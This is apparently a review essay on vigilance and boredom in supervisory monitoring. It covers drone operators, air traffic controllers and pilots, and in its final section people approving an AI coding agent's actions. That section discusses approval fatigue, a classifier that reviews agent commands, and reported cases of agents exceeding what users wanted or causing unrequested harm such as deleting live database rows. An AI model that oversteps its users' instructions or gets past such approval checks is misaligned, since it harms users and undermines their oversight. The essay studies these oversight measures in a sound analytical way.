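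Ryan Wohleber and colleagues (2019) simulated this job to test whether the depletion account holds outside standard laboratory vigilance tasks. Gerald Matthews, a leading proponent of that account, was one of the researchers. In the study, 131 students each supervised four drones for two hours. The researchers kept the pace slow, at about two tasks a minute, to produce passive fatigue.

Two of the tasks involved images from the drones. In the easier one, students counted the green diamonds among other shapes, and the software suggested an answer. In the harder one, the software marked the tanks it classified as enemies and recommended whether to authorize a strike. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in their dimensions and the length of their guns. Students had 20 seconds to confirm the recommendation or choose the opposite before the image expired. Each task came up 60 times.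 The software was right 60% of the time for about half the students (24 wrong recommendations per task) and 86.7% of the time for the others (8 wrong recommendations per task).

The table gives the change in accuracy since the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.8 a large one.

| Minutes into the watch | Tanks, software 60% right | Tanks, software 86.7% right | Diamonds, software 60% right | Diamonds, software 86.7% right |
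|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.29 | −0.79 | −0.95 | −0.49 |
| 30–45 | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.37 |
| 45–60 | −0.62 | −0.09 | −1.05 | −0.81 |
| 60–75 | −0.53 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| 75–90 | −1.04 | −1.02 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 90–105 | −1.99 | −0.37 | −0.39 | +0.18 |
| 105–120 | +0.17 | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.28 |

Some of these jumps look too abrupt to be changes in attention. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine images of each kind, and the software's reliability varied a little between periods, so some periods may have been harder. The decline in the first column is more convincing because it lasted a full hour. Students with the less reliable software got steadily worse at judging tanks, while accuracy on the diamonds mostly held steady in the second hour.

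### A decline in an easy job

Part of this pattern fits the depletion account, because accuracy fell most when the work was most demanding, on the harder task with the less reliable software. By the test Saxby and colleagues proposed, this suggests that operators were short of attention rather than failing to apply it. An underload theorist would have expected unreliable software to help, because recommendations that are wrong four times in ten interrupt the monotony.

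The other results fit depletion theory poorly. Students rated their workload at about 36 out of 100, far below the ratings from Grier and colleagues' inspectors. They were no more distressed afterwards than before, although their task engagement had dropped by 1.3 standard deviations. Performance also declined later than it usually does in the laboratory. Students with the less reliable software judged tanks about as well after 45 minutes as at the start. Task engagement, which Matthews proposed as a marker of available attention, was related to accuracy only weakly, and only on the easier task.

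Wohleber and colleagues suggest that even light work slowly drained attention, until after an hour or so too little was left for the tanks. Motivation also fell, then rose again near the end because students could see on the map that the drones were finishing their routes. The researchers conclude that resource theory needs to be modified to cover motivation and how people change strategy when they handle several tasks in a dull job.

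The recovery in the last 15 minutes is the strongest reason to agree with them. Accuracy returned to its starting level even though nobody had rested. Unless the last images happened to be easy, the students could have done much better a few minutes earlier. Mackworth's telephone message to his watchers had a similar effect. Depleted attention may have made the tank task harder, but it can't by itself explain a decline that people reverse as soon as they know the task is about to end.

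### Overruling the software more often

With the tanks, students confirmed fewer of the software's recommendations as the watch went on, and the decline was steepest with the less reliable software. Given the software's accuracy, they confirmed too often at the start and too rarely by the end. With the diamonds, there was no clear trend. Wohleber and colleagues had expected students to confirm more over time, on the theory that tired people try to save effort and confirming a recommendation spares them the judgment.

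The researchers think that weighing a recommendation is a separate task, and that tired students dropped it and judged the tanks on their own, even when the software would have helped them. The students may also have learned to distrust the software, though they had already practiced with it for about an hour. Or their judgment may have got worse, which would make them disagree with good recommendations by mistake. This last effect is small when the software is poor. If a student ignores software that is right 60% of the time, and the student's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, their agreement with the software falls only from 58% to 54%.

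Neither accuracy nor agreement directly measures how many of the software's errors the students caught. For the tank task, which had only two possible answers, the two figures together determine it:

H = ½ + (A − R) / [2(1 − p)],

where H is the share of wrong recommendations that a student overrules, A is the student's accuracy, R is the share of all recommendations the student confirms, and p is the share that are right. Suppose a student with the 60% software starts with an accuracy of 80% and confirms 65% of recommendations, and later has an accuracy of 70% and confirms 50%. H rises from 69% to 75%. The student catches more of the software's errors than before, but now also overrules a third of its correct recommendations, up from an eighth. Falling accuracy can therefore come from rejecting good advice rather than from missing bad advice. In this task that is no comfort, because some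 of the good advice was not to fire.

This experiment is weak evidence about how people supervise software that is nearly always right, because even the more reliable version made an error about every 15 minutes on each task, often enough to keep reminding students to check it. Cummings and Mitchell found signs of automation bias, the tendency to go along with software without checking it enough, among people who supervised several drones under "management by exception", in which the software acts unless the operator vetoes it. In Wohleber's simulator, the software needed the student's consent to act, so inattentive students let images expire, more often after the first 45 minutes. Under management by exception, the same inattention would have let the strike go ahead.

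### Acting on a warning

Two earlier experiments seem to show that involvement prevents the decline. Gunn and colleagues (2005) had people watch for threat warnings during a 32.4-minute simulated drone mission, and they became worse at detecting the warnings over time. When Parsons and colleagues (2007) let people use a mouse to destroy the threats they detected, the decline disappeared, according to Wohleber and colleagues.

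The designs don't support such a simple contrast. Gunn's participants also had to act on each detection, because a warning led them to a second task in which they located the target by hand. Their detection still declined. Gunn and colleagues also found that people rated the workload of the watch as surprisingly low, but Parsons and colleagues, in *Detection-Action Linkage in Vigilance*, did not confirm this. Something else about the task or the participants may therefore have differed.

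The 2007 experiment offers a better comparison, because some people could destroy the threats and others could only report them. Those who could destroy them detected more and felt less stress. This is fair evidence that being able to act helps, but involvement may not be the reason. Shooting at a threat also gives a short break from watching, and it may make the task more like a game. If the threat disappears when hit, the operator learns that the detection was correct. A designer could provide that feedback without a weapon, so it would be useful to test it alone. Detecting more threats overall also doesn't mean that detection declined more slowly, and the same distinction applies to the stopped cars in Greenlee's driving simulator. Air traffic control and piloting provide further tests of involvement.

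### Making work during a four-hour watch

Mary Cummings's laboratory at MIT studied what people do when a drone system requires little input from them. In the experiment that Hart reports, 30 people each supervised four unmanned vehicles for four hours, searching for targets, tracking them and destroying the hostile ones. There were only four targets, and one became available to find each hour. The software prompted the operator to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants sat side by side in groups of three, each working on a separate mission. They had snacks, magazines, phones and a spare screen for the internet, and cameras recorded where they directed their attention.

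On average, the operators spent 34% of the time attending only to the mission, 22% watching it while doing something else, such as eating, and 44% ignoring it. One operator slept for nearly half an hour. Undivided attention declined from hour to hour, then leveled off in the last two hours.

The mission required operators to act only 1.87% of the time, but they kept themselves busy 11.4% of the time by setting up extra searches, requesting new plans and editing targets. Operators who had to review plans most often ended up no busier overall than the others. Hart concludes that people crave at least a moderate workload, which fits underload theory. But the extra searches could also find targets sooner, and the best performer stood to win a $250 gift card, so operators probably did some of this work to perform better. Busier operators tended to find and destroy targets faster but track them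 worse, apparently because they interrupted software that tracked well when left alone.

The winner attended only to the mission for 75% of the time and ignored it for 12%. The runner-up ignored it for 37%. He spent two hours in a political argument with another participant, but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. The people who came sixth and seventh ignored the mission for about 70% of the time. The top eight ignored it for 41% of the time on average, and Hart's figures imply about 45% for the other 22. The gap in undivided attention was larger, at 42% for the top eight and about 31% for the rest, and the top eight were also slightly busier. Across all 30 people, the link between undivided attention and performance was not statistically significant.

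Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, infer that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently. Whether this works depends on how long a problem stays visible. The runner-up looked back about every 86 seconds, which was often enough when vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. An operator who looked back at that rate would miss nearly every robot that strayed into the road for a few seconds. Gao, in another MIT dissertation on low workloads, found that reduced attention did more harm when the task was difficult, so the runner-up's success may also have depended on how easy the mission was.

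These operators may not have suffered a vigilance decrement in the usual sense. Mastracchio and colleagues report that the operators' reaction times to the system's prompts generally shortened over the four hours, even as their attention to the screen declined. Practice could explain the faster reactions. The experiment included only four targets, too few to show whether detection fell.

The laboratory then tried to teach the runner-up's habit to others. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students do two four-hour sessions, one of them with chimes that became more and less frequent in a regular cycle. Average scores were slightly, but not significantly, lower with the chimes, and some students were confused about why they were being alerted when they were already paying attention. The chimes seemed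 to guide only the most distracted student, who scored above the group's average with them and below it without them. His own score was still lower with the chimes than without them, so his result is weak evidence for recommending them.

These nine students ignored the mission for only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment, though the job was almost the same. They were less prone to boredom than the average American, according to a questionnaire, and earned $200 a session instead of $125. They also kept themselves busy for 14.6% of the time, though the mission required only 2.1%. A designer therefore can't predict from the job alone how much of a watch an operator will spend ignoring the mission.

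### Would more drones help?

An operator left idle by four drones might be less bored with eight or 20, but one person can handle only so many. Engineers estimate the upper limit as about 1 + N/I drones, where N is the number of minutes a drone can run on its own and I is the number of minutes of attention it then needs. If each drone runs for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the limit is about 11.

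*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* explains why the real number is lower. A drone has to wait while the operator is dealing with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If W is the average wait, the limit becomes 1 + N/(I + W), and a wait of one minute cuts the limit from 11 drones to six. Operators take longer to notice as their attention fades, so the number of drones one person can safely handle may shrink during a watch. The formula sets no minimum number of drones, because it doesn't consider boredom.

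Adding drones can leave an operator both bored and overloaded on the same shift. Suppose each drone needs attention 2% of the time, independently of the others. With four drones, the operator has nothing to do 92% of the time, and two or more drones need help at once 0.2% of the time. With 20 drones, the operator is still idle 67% of the time, but two or more drones need help at once 6% of the time. Real demands are likely to cluster more, since bad weather or an attack affects several drones together.

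The evidence on when boredom turns into overload is indirect. Szalma and Teo (2012) had people monitor one, two, four or eight displays in a laboratory. As the demands grew, accuracy fell and workload and stress rose. These results show the effects of overload, but the task had a steady stream of events, without the long gaps that make drone work dull.

*Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2020) examined drone supervision under overload. Wohleber and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work, which used the same simulator at a much faster pace. Overloaded operators judged images less accurately, left more of them unexamined and used the software less. Over time, the students on the slow watch also tended to leave more images unexamined and use the software less. An employer who sees unexamined images and ignored recommendations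 therefore can't tell from them whether to give the operator more drones or fewer.

Hart compared the four-hour mission with an earlier ten-minute version that kept people busy for 30% to 70% of the time. The slow mission produced both the best and the worst scores, and Hart takes this as a sign that some people perform best under low workload and others perform worst. The number of targets could also explain the result. The slow mission had two hostile targets and the fast one had five, and extreme scores are more likely with fewer targets. If everyone had a 60% chance of destroying each target, 36% of people would destroy both and 16% neither. In the experiment, just over a third destroyed both and five of the 30 destroyed neither. With five targets, the same chance would lead only 8% of people to destroy all of them and 1% to destroy none. The missions also differed in length and speed,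 so the comparison can't show which workload is best.

None of these experiments varied the number of drones over a long watch while measuring how many failures the operator caught, which is the only way to locate the crossover directly. Where it falls probably depends on how people respond once they are overloaded. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators who reached their limit adopted two very different strategies, with varying success.

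Until somebody runs that experiment, a fixed number of drones per operator is a poor target. An employer could instead let an operator keep more drones during quiet periods and pass some to a colleague when several need help at once. The colleague would then have to work out what each drone is doing while some of them already need help. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) treats this kind of coordination between operators as a burden in itself, which an employer would have to weigh against the relief from overload.

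## Air traffic controllers and pilots: adding involvement to monitoring

An employer can change how much a person does with each system, rather than how many systems the person watches. Underload theorists would expect greater involvement to keep attention from slipping, and aviation researchers have tested this idea in several ways.

An air traffic controller follows aircraft on a radar display and tells pilots to turn, climb or slow down so that they stay apart. Software already predicts flight paths and warns of some conflicts, but the controller decides what to do. *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) describes a European plan for a high level of automation by 2040. Controllers would then supervise the software and step in when it fails. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) warned that too little work can do as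 much harm as too much. It noted that controllers also make errors when traffic is light, and that research on overload had led people to neglect underload.

"Involvement" can mean at least three things. Controllers can make a token response, such as clicking on an aircraft, which requires hardly any judgment. They can answer a question that requires them to find something out about the traffic. Or they can have real control, deciding where an aircraft goes and seeing the result. Any of these might help with detection (noticing that the automation has made a mistake) or takeover (doing the job well after the automation stops), but a controller could be good at one and bad at the other.

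### A click for every aircraft

Pop and colleagues (2012) trained sixteen students at the Georgia Institute of Technology for six weeks on a simulator of future American air traffic control. The students then spent four weeks monitoring flow corridors, lanes of airspace in which technology keeps the aircraft apart, and looked for cases where it failed to do so. In some conditions they also had to click on each aircraft, a token response meant to keep them engaged.

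The students' performance declined during the watch unless they had practiced extensively and also had to click. Badea and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that engagement improves the detection of failures, which is a broader claim than this result supports.

Neither account of vigilance predicts that clicking would fail at first and help after practice. If monotony turns responses into habits, clicking should help most while it is new and least after weeks of repetition, when students can do it without thinking. Depletion theory can explain why clicking failed at first, since an unfamiliar action takes attention, and why practice removed that demand on attention. But removing the demand should only make the clicking students do as well as those who just watched, and the clicking students did better.

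Perhaps clicking helped by making students look around the screen. They had to find each aircraft before they could click on it, so they couldn't go for long without looking at every part of the screen. Researchers could test this by having one group click on the aircraft and another click equally often on a button in the corner. If only the first group improved, the benefit would come from where people look, and a display that guided their eyes might also work.

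Clicking once for each flight would add little to a controller's work, though the weeks of practice are a greater burden. In the sector that Badea and colleagues simulated, 45 flights passed through each hour, so a controller would click less than once a minute.

### Steering aircraft that don't exist

Badea and colleagues borrowed the idea of planted threats from airport screening, putting fictional aircraft on the radar display and having people steer them among the real ones. The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology. Most had taken air traffic control courses but had no professional training. For 67 minutes, the participants supervised software that directed about 11 simulated aircraft at a time. They had to report any two aircraft that came within five nautical miles of each other, any that flew too close to restricted airspace, and any that left the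 sector by the wrong exit.

Half of the participants also each had about two fictional aircraft to steer. The software ignored these, so it could turn a real aircraft toward a fictional one, and the participant then had to move the fictional one out of the way. The researchers made the fictional aircraft blue and gave them a different shape to avoid deceiving anyone or making the job more stressful. Unlike a planted gun, which gives a screener practice at finding guns, the fictional aircraft gave participants practice at steering, while the mistakes they had to report occurred among the real aircraft.

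All 16 participants caught all seven mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether fictional aircraft improve detection. The task was probably too easy. Participants knew which kinds of mistake to expect, and one occurred about every ten minutes. Many said the mistakes kept them alert, so even the people without fictional aircraft weren't bored the way a real supervisor of reliable software would be.

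The groups did differ in their false reports. Five of the eight people with fictional aircraft reported something that wasn't a problem, usually an aircraft that turned late, compared with one of the eight without. Badea and colleagues suggest that the fictional aircraft may have made people more aware of the traffic, so that they noticed borderline cases. But resolving conflicts all hour may instead have made them readier to see one. In signal detection terms, that would be a looser criterion rather than higher sensitivity, and nobody can tell the two apart here because every participant caught every real problem. With groups this small, a split at least this uneven would also occur by chance about one time in eight.

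The researchers' main evidence for steadier engagement is that people with fictional aircraft clicked about as often before the automation failed as afterward, whereas the others clicked much more once they had to take over. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only the people with fictional aircraft had something to steer before the failure. They would have clicked more steadily than the others even if they had ignored the real traffic.

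When the automation failed, an alert appeared, the fictional aircraft vanished, and everyone directed the real ones by hand for 12 minutes. Steering fictional aircraft for the previous hour made no reliable difference to how efficiently people did this. The people without fictional aircraft gave more commands in the first few minutes, but this could be because they were scrambling or because they responded promptly.

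Fictional aircraft also had drawbacks. Some participants found them distracting, and the group that had them felt they learned less about the situation from the display. Four of the eight people in that group treated the fictional aircraft as real, while the other four gave them low priority. The first four were slower to report the one case in which two real aircraft came too close. But they were no slower than the people who had no fictional aircraft, and four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

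An earlier report of the same experiment, *Gamification for Increased Vigilance and Skill Retention*, says in its summary that fictional flights improved supervisory performance. The 2025 article drops this claim and reports no significant change. It recommends more research with professional controllers and suggests letting them turn on the fictional flights when traffic is light.

### Questions about the traffic

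Kim, Borst and Mulder at Delft had also tried asking supervisors questions, in *Situation Awareness Prompts* (2022). They wanted to maintain situation awareness, which means knowing what is on the display, what it implies and what will happen next. About every 100 seconds, a window beside the radar display showed a yes-or-no question, and the supervisor had 30 seconds to answer. An easy question was whether a certain aircraft was heavy, and a hard one was whether two aircraft would come into conflict in about 40 seconds.

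Kim gives a fuller account of the experiment in *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*. Eight students each supervised automated traffic in eight 11-minute runs. In four of the runs, the automation stopped after seven minutes and the student had to direct the traffic. Some runs had easier questions and others had harder ones.

The students reported less workload just after a failure if they had been answering the harder questions, but the type of question had no significant effect on how far apart they kept the aircraft, how often a collision warning was active, or how far they sent aircraft off course. Every run had questions, so the experiment can't show that questions are better than none. It also didn't test detection, because the students didn't have to find the automation's mistakes.

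The students' comments afterward are more useful to a designer. They thought questions helped when they pointed to a pair of aircraft that later came into conflict, but found many of the easy questions trivial. Some of the hard questions were so vague that students guessed, and they got about as many right as with the easy ones. A question that people can answer by guessing requires hardly more than a token response.

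This fits the driving experiments, where how much a question helped depended on where it made people look. But to ask about the right pair of aircraft, the software must already have detected a possible conflict, in which case it could simply warn the controller. Questions are least likely to direct attention to the mistakes that matter most here, which are the software's own undetected errors.

### Controllers who only watch

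In the 1990s, American planners considered Free Flight, a scheme in which pilots would keep their own aircraft apart and controllers would mostly monitor. This led Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) to compare working controllers in two roles. In one, the controllers found conflicts and gave instructions to resolve them, and in the other they only clicked a button when they noticed a conflict.

According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a set of research notes on the experiment, being in charge of the traffic had no significant effect on how many conflicts the controllers missed. The amount of traffic had a large effect whether or not they were in charge. They missed 15% of conflicts with an average of 11 aircraft on the display and 65% with 17.

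Participants noticed conflicts sooner when they had real control, on average 251 seconds in advance, compared with 197 seconds when they were monitoring. The whole difference came from heavy traffic, where monitoring delayed detection by nearly two minutes. An airliner flying at 450 knots covers about 15 nautical miles in that time, three times the separation that Badea's participants had to maintain.

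Different incentives can't fully explain why monitors responded later than controllers, because the same incentives produced no delay in moderate traffic. Controllers act early because a late conflict is harder to solve, whereas monitors could have noticed the conflicts just as early but seen no hurry to click.

The result fits neither account well. Underload theory would predict that passive monitoring does the most harm when traffic is light, but it did none then. Depletion theory would correctly predict that heavy traffic is harmful, but it would also predict that controllers who have to resolve conflicts as well as find them will be slower than those who only find them. They were faster, and controllers rated their workload about the same in both roles.

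Controllers who direct traffic also know things that monitors have to work out. A controller who has told an aircraft to turn left knows where it is going and why, and in heavy traffic this knowledge saves a good deal of checking. If it explains the controllers' advantage, a display of each aircraft's planned movements might give monitors some of the same benefit. The experiment compared roles rather than early and late parts of a watch, so it provides little evidence about whether directing traffic slows the decline in vigilance.

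Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control*, made a similar comparison in 30-minute simulations. Controllers found monitoring less demanding than active control, but they were less aware of the situation when monitoring, especially in heavy traffic. They believed their awareness hadn't changed. This is a problem for the proposal that controllers should switch on fictional flights when they need them, because controllers who have lost track of the traffic may not realize it.

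Keeping controllers in charge of everything would mean not using the automation. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues consider a compromise: software fully controls some flights and a person controls the rest. The person would have real work with consequences, without invented aircraft on the screen. But when a flight under human control approaches an automated one, one of them has to give way. Badea and colleagues warn that the software's actions may conflict with the controller's plan, which could frustrate the controller or create an unsafe situation.

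### Ten minutes at the controls

A person could also take over the automated task for a while and then hand it back. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation lasting three half-hour sessions. Participants had to keep the aircraft on course and manage its fuel by hand. An automated system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions, and participants had to notice when it failed.

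For the first 40 minutes, every group was unlikely to detect these failures. Then one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring badly did the same. The remaining participants left the engine task to the automation throughout. When the automation resumed, both groups that had used manual control detected significantly more failures than before.

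Among the aviation experiments, this is the clearest success for involvement. People caught more of the automation's failures after the manual period had ended, and that period took up ten minutes of an hour and a half. The tradeoff would be less favorable for the robot company, because its operator leaves 24 robots unwatched while driving one, whereas the simulator participants didn't have to stop watching anything when they took manual control.

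However, this result doesn't straightforwardly support the underload account. The participants were steering and moving fuel the whole time, yet they missed most of what happened on the engine gauges. Their other work in the cockpit hadn't kept them attentive to the automated task, and may have drawn them away from it. Kim describes a similar earlier experiment in which people detected more than 70% of malfunctions when they did the monitoring task by hand and far fewer when they relied on automation.

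Manual control may have helped by reminding people to look at the gauges. It also gave them ten minutes of practice at recognizing a malfunction, and perhaps taught them that malfunctions were common. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one group a manual period with no malfunctions. If that group also detected more failures afterward, neither practice nor changed expectations could explain the improvement.

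Returning the task only to poor monitors spares everyone else the extra work. But an airline using this method would have to know who was monitoring badly, and real automation fails too rarely for the airline to find out. The airline would have to plant failures, as airports plant fake threats to rate their screeners.

In most monitoring experiments, the automation fails many times, so people learn to expect it. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people monitor an automated system that failed only once. Fewer of them noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early, which shows that the decline doesn't depend on a long series of signals. A single failure is also closer to conditions in the cockpit, where a pilot may never have seen the automation fail in a particular way. Researchers prefer to repeat failures because testing each person only once requires many people.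 An experiment needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 90% detection rate from an 80% one. Nobody has shown that ten minutes of manual control helps people catch a failure that happens once.

### Busy pilots and idle ones

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, watched airline pilots do their routine monitoring. Unlike laboratory volunteers, who usually stare at a display, pilots have other duties, such as answering the radio, that can arise at any moment. The pilots' monitoring did not get worse over long periods, but they still missed things, for two different reasons.

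Pilots turned to other tasks when they came up, and then missed things. With no other task, they had time to monitor but reported a lot of mind-wandering. They often saved it for times when it would do no visible harm, such as when nothing needed checking. If no such time came, their minds wandered anyway, and they again missed things.

So pilots missed things both when they had more to do and when they had less. An upside-down U in performance would produce this pattern, but the two kinds of miss could also have separate causes. A pilot talking to a controller isn't looking at the altitude, however fresh or interested they are. The pilots' habit of choosing harmless moments also suggests that they had some control over their attention, which someone whose attention was exhausted shouldn't have.

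Schooler's summary draws on both accounts. In an interview published by UC Santa Barbara (2015), he called extended, uninterrupted monitoring "draining" and said the antidote was interruptions that break up the monotony, but added that the interruptions also contributed to lapses. The university concluded that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers, even with careful selection and training. That is too pessimistic, because Pop's students improved with practice when they also had something to click on.

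The pilots' other duties were important but did not help with monitoring, and neither did the steering and fuel management in Parasuraman's simulator. In both cases, the extra work concerned something other than the instrument that might show a failure. An airline that gives a bored pilot more paperwork would therefore add interruptions, whereas asking the pilot to fly part of the descent by hand would at least direct attention to the altitude and speed.

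### Catching failures and taking over

| What the person did | Detection | Takeover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on each aircraft (Pop and colleagues) | No decline, but only after long practice | No test | A few seconds per aircraft, and weeks of practice |
| Answered questions about the traffic (Kim and colleagues) | No test | Less workload after harder questions, but no better control | Some annoyance and guessing |
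| Steered fictional aircraft (Badea and colleagues) | No answer, since everyone caught everything | No reliable difference | Distraction, and perhaps false reports |
| Controlled all the traffic (Metzger and Parasuraman) | As many misses, but earlier detection in heavy traffic | No test | The benefits of automation |
| Took back one task for ten minutes (Parasuraman and colleagues) | More failures caught afterward | No test | Ten minutes without automation |

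The evidence suggests that people detect failures better when they have real control over the thing that may fail. Requiring a token response may also help well-trained people, though only one small experiment supports this. No method has improved how well people control the system after taking over, but both experiments that tested this were too small to rule out a useful effect.

Research on flying skills suggests that a better method would have to preserve pilots' cognitive skills in particular. Casner (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though they rarely practiced them. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed.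 Bainbridge's worry about the decay of manual skills thus seems to apply more to these cognitive tasks than to physical control of the aircraft. Steering a fictional aircraft exercises some of the same skills, and so does answering a good question about what will happen next. The weak results from Delft are therefore a reason to write better questions and test them on more people.

Depletion theory has trouble explaining the successes. A meta-analysis that Wohleber and colleagues cite found that sensitivity declines more when the monitoring task is harder, so adding work should make monitoring worse. A depletion theorist can reply that clicking uses the hand and not the eyes, but that explains only why a click might do no harm, not why it would help. The ten minutes of manual control might count as a break from monitoring, but people spent them on the same gauges while still managing the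 steering and fuel, and Helton and Russell found that even a change of task restored less than rest did. That leaves Matthews's proposal that engagement increases the supply of attention, which fits these successes but is hard to falsify.

Depletion theory better explains the effect of the number of aircraft. In an older radar simulation, 48 men watched for rare signals for two hours. Those with four or eight targets kept responding at the same speed, while those with 16 became steadily slower. If boredom were the cause, the men with four targets should have slowed the most. Together with the misses in Metzger and Parasuraman's heavy traffic, this suggests that involvement can't make up for giving a person too much to watch. An air traffic service would have to limit the traffic first and then decide how much of it people should control.

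It could also try to detect when a controller needs more to do. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, reviewed 34 studies of sensors and software that estimate vigilance from brain activity, eye movements and other signs. They conclude that current systems can't reliably tell an underloaded controller from an overloaded one. A mistake could be dangerous, because it could lead to an overloaded controller being given extra aircraft.

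Even a fairly good sensor would interrupt people too often. One system in the review classified the workload of 12 people with 75% accuracy. Suppose a sensor is right 75% of the time, whether or not the controller is paying attention, and the controller's attention lapses 10% of the time. The sensor would raise an alarm 30% of the time, and three out of four alarms would be false. A fixed schedule avoids this problem because nobody has to detect lapses. In Parasuraman's experiment, the group that took back the engine task at a set time improved.

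## Approving the actions of an AI coding agent

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a programmer's computer. Given a task such as fixing a bug, it reads and edits files and runs commands, often dozens in a row. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, but the same access would let the agent wipe a database or publish a password. The agent can stop before each action and ask its supervisor for approval, whereas an air traffic controller has to search the display for the software's mistakes.

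Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission in this way. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in Manual mode it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user reads the proposed action and approves or refuses it.

Approving an agent's actions is easier than Mackworth's clock test because the prompt stays until the user answers it, so the user can't miss that a decision is due. But the user still has to recognize the rare dangerous command among many safe ones, as an airport screener has to recognize a gun. Unlike the screener, the user is also trying to do other work, which every prompt delays.

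Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the usual result of asking people to approve an agent's actions "approval fatigue", meaning that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. This definition describes only behavior, so boredom would fit it as well as the exhaustion the name suggests.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports an experiment on how often people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

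The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head figures imply the following counts:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
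| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both, they would together have stopped 943, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of them, which suggests that it doesn't score well simply by blocking nearly everything. It did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them.

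The testers' low score is harder to interpret. They were probably less careful than they would be at work because they had nothing of their own to lose, but knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful.

Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. For a designer, the low starting point matters more than the fall. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so a break that completely restored their attention would still leave most of these commands undetected. The depletion and underload accounts both explain why people get worse during a watch, but neither explains why the testers did so poorly from the start.

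### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic infers that many click without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

Users' settings are better evidence. About 62% of users have either told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands or used a mode that skips the permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. These users may be tired of the prompts, bored by them or in a hurry. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more.

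Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how harmful each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

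This comparison covers real work, but users mostly chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flag more harmless sessions in auto mode than in Manual mode, auto mode's percentage will be lower even if the two modes cause equal harm.

### Why refusals might fall

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the command's timing was random, so it's possible that nobody's attention changed. Suppose careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 2%. Hasty testers get through more prompts because they click faster. If two-thirds of the testers who saw the command early were careful, but only one in eight of those who saw it after 50 prompts were, refusals would drop from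 17% to 5% without any tester changing their behavior.

If individual testers did get worse, depletion could be the reason. They had to judge a new command at each prompt, and fifty judgments may use up a good deal of attention. But the agent waits for an answer, so the testers could presumably have rested between prompts, which people in a classic vigilance task can't do.

Monotony seems a more natural explanation. The right answer to nearly every prompt is yes, so approving could become automatic, as pressing the key does in Robertson and Manly's task.

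Testers may also have examined commands less closely without any lapse of attention, because they had learned that danger was rare. A tester might start out expecting one command in ten to be dangerous, as if they had already seen ten commands and one was dangerous. After 50 safe commands, they would expect one in 60, and could reasonably examine the next command less closely. The prevalence effect in airport screening could arise in the same way.

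Habit develops over a longer period. Someone who has approved thousands of prompts over several months may click to approve as soon as the box appears, whether or not they are bored. This could explain why refusals were so rare from the start, but it doesn't easily explain a further fall within one session.

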